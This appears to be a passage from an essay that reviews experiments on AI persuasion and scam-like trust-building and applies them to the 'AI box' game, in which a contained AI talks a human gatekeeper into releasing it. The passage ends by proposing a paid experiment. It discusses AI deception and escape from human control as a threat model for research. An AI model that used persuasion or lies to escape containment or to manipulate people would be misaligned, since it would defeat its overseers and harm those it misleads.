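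When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a human did. But people working alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, so Claude misled people on roughly 15 questions in every 100, and the human persuaders on about 8. So paying people for correct answers didn't make them immune to persuasion, although they still avoided the wrong answer more than half the time.

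Claude's advantage over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each question after that. People who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. A guard who catches an AI in a lie before opening the box might similarly become harder to persuade.

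Two other experiments tested whether a warning helps. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of a catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a real e-book to keep. When people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one. When a chatbot tried to persuade them to pick a sponsored book, 61.2% did. Telling people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelling those books, lowered the figure only to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

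Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a much better result with a warning of a few sentences. They told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The participants then discussed a political question with a model instructed to change their minds. Those who had read the warning changed their attitudes about 48% less than those who hadn't. Adding which side the model would take didn't reduce the change significantly further.

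The difference may exist because the sponsored books were no worse than the others, so readers lost nothing by following the advice, whereas people in the political experiment usually had an opinion to defend. A gatekeeper who has made the impossibility claim is more like the people with opinions, which suggests his warning would help him. But the warned participants still moved about half as far as the others.

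### Role-play and the guard's single decision

One experiment bears directly on cooperative play. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked persuaders to talk a target into choosing one of three policy proposals. Each target was assigned values, such as wanting fast AI development, and lacked some facts about the proposals. Some targets were programs that changed their choice only if new facts served those values. With these targets, OpenAI's model o3 did no better than chance unless it could see the target's values and knowledge. When people played the same role, o3 outperformed human persuaders.

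Moore and colleagues attribute this partly to the human targets being cooperative and susceptible to rhetoric. People playing a role can therefore give way even when the role gives them no reason to, as the cooperative-play explanation requires. But o3 also did better than human persuaders when people acted on their own values, so its success isn't limited to role-play.

Persuasion can also affect whether people comply with a request. Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, describes a simulated scam in which the scammer wins the victim's trust before asking for anything. Participants trusted the chatbot more than they trusted human operators, and were more likely to do as it asked.

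Together these experiments leave little doubt that current AI can persuade ordinary people by text, often better than skilled humans can. None of them tested someone who knew what the AI wanted, had decided beforehand to refuse, and had only that one decision to make. Average changes in attitude are a poor predictor of what such a person would do. If an AI shifts attitudes by an average of eight points out of 100, nearly all determined guards might still refuse, or a few might be persuaded enough to open the box.

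Box games with language models haven't filled this gap. In October 2025, someone played a boxed AI and asked Claude to play the person talking to it, but Claude declined. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) examines how well an AI can persuade other AIs in a simulated prison, where language models play both the prisoner and the guard, so it doesn't test persuasion of a human guard.

The missing experiment would have a language model play the AI and paid strangers play the gatekeepers, with a bonus for each gatekeeper who refused to release it. Fatigue wouldn't affect the model, so 40 games would be easy to arrange. At £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, 40 gatekeepers playing for two hours each would cost £960 plus bonuses.
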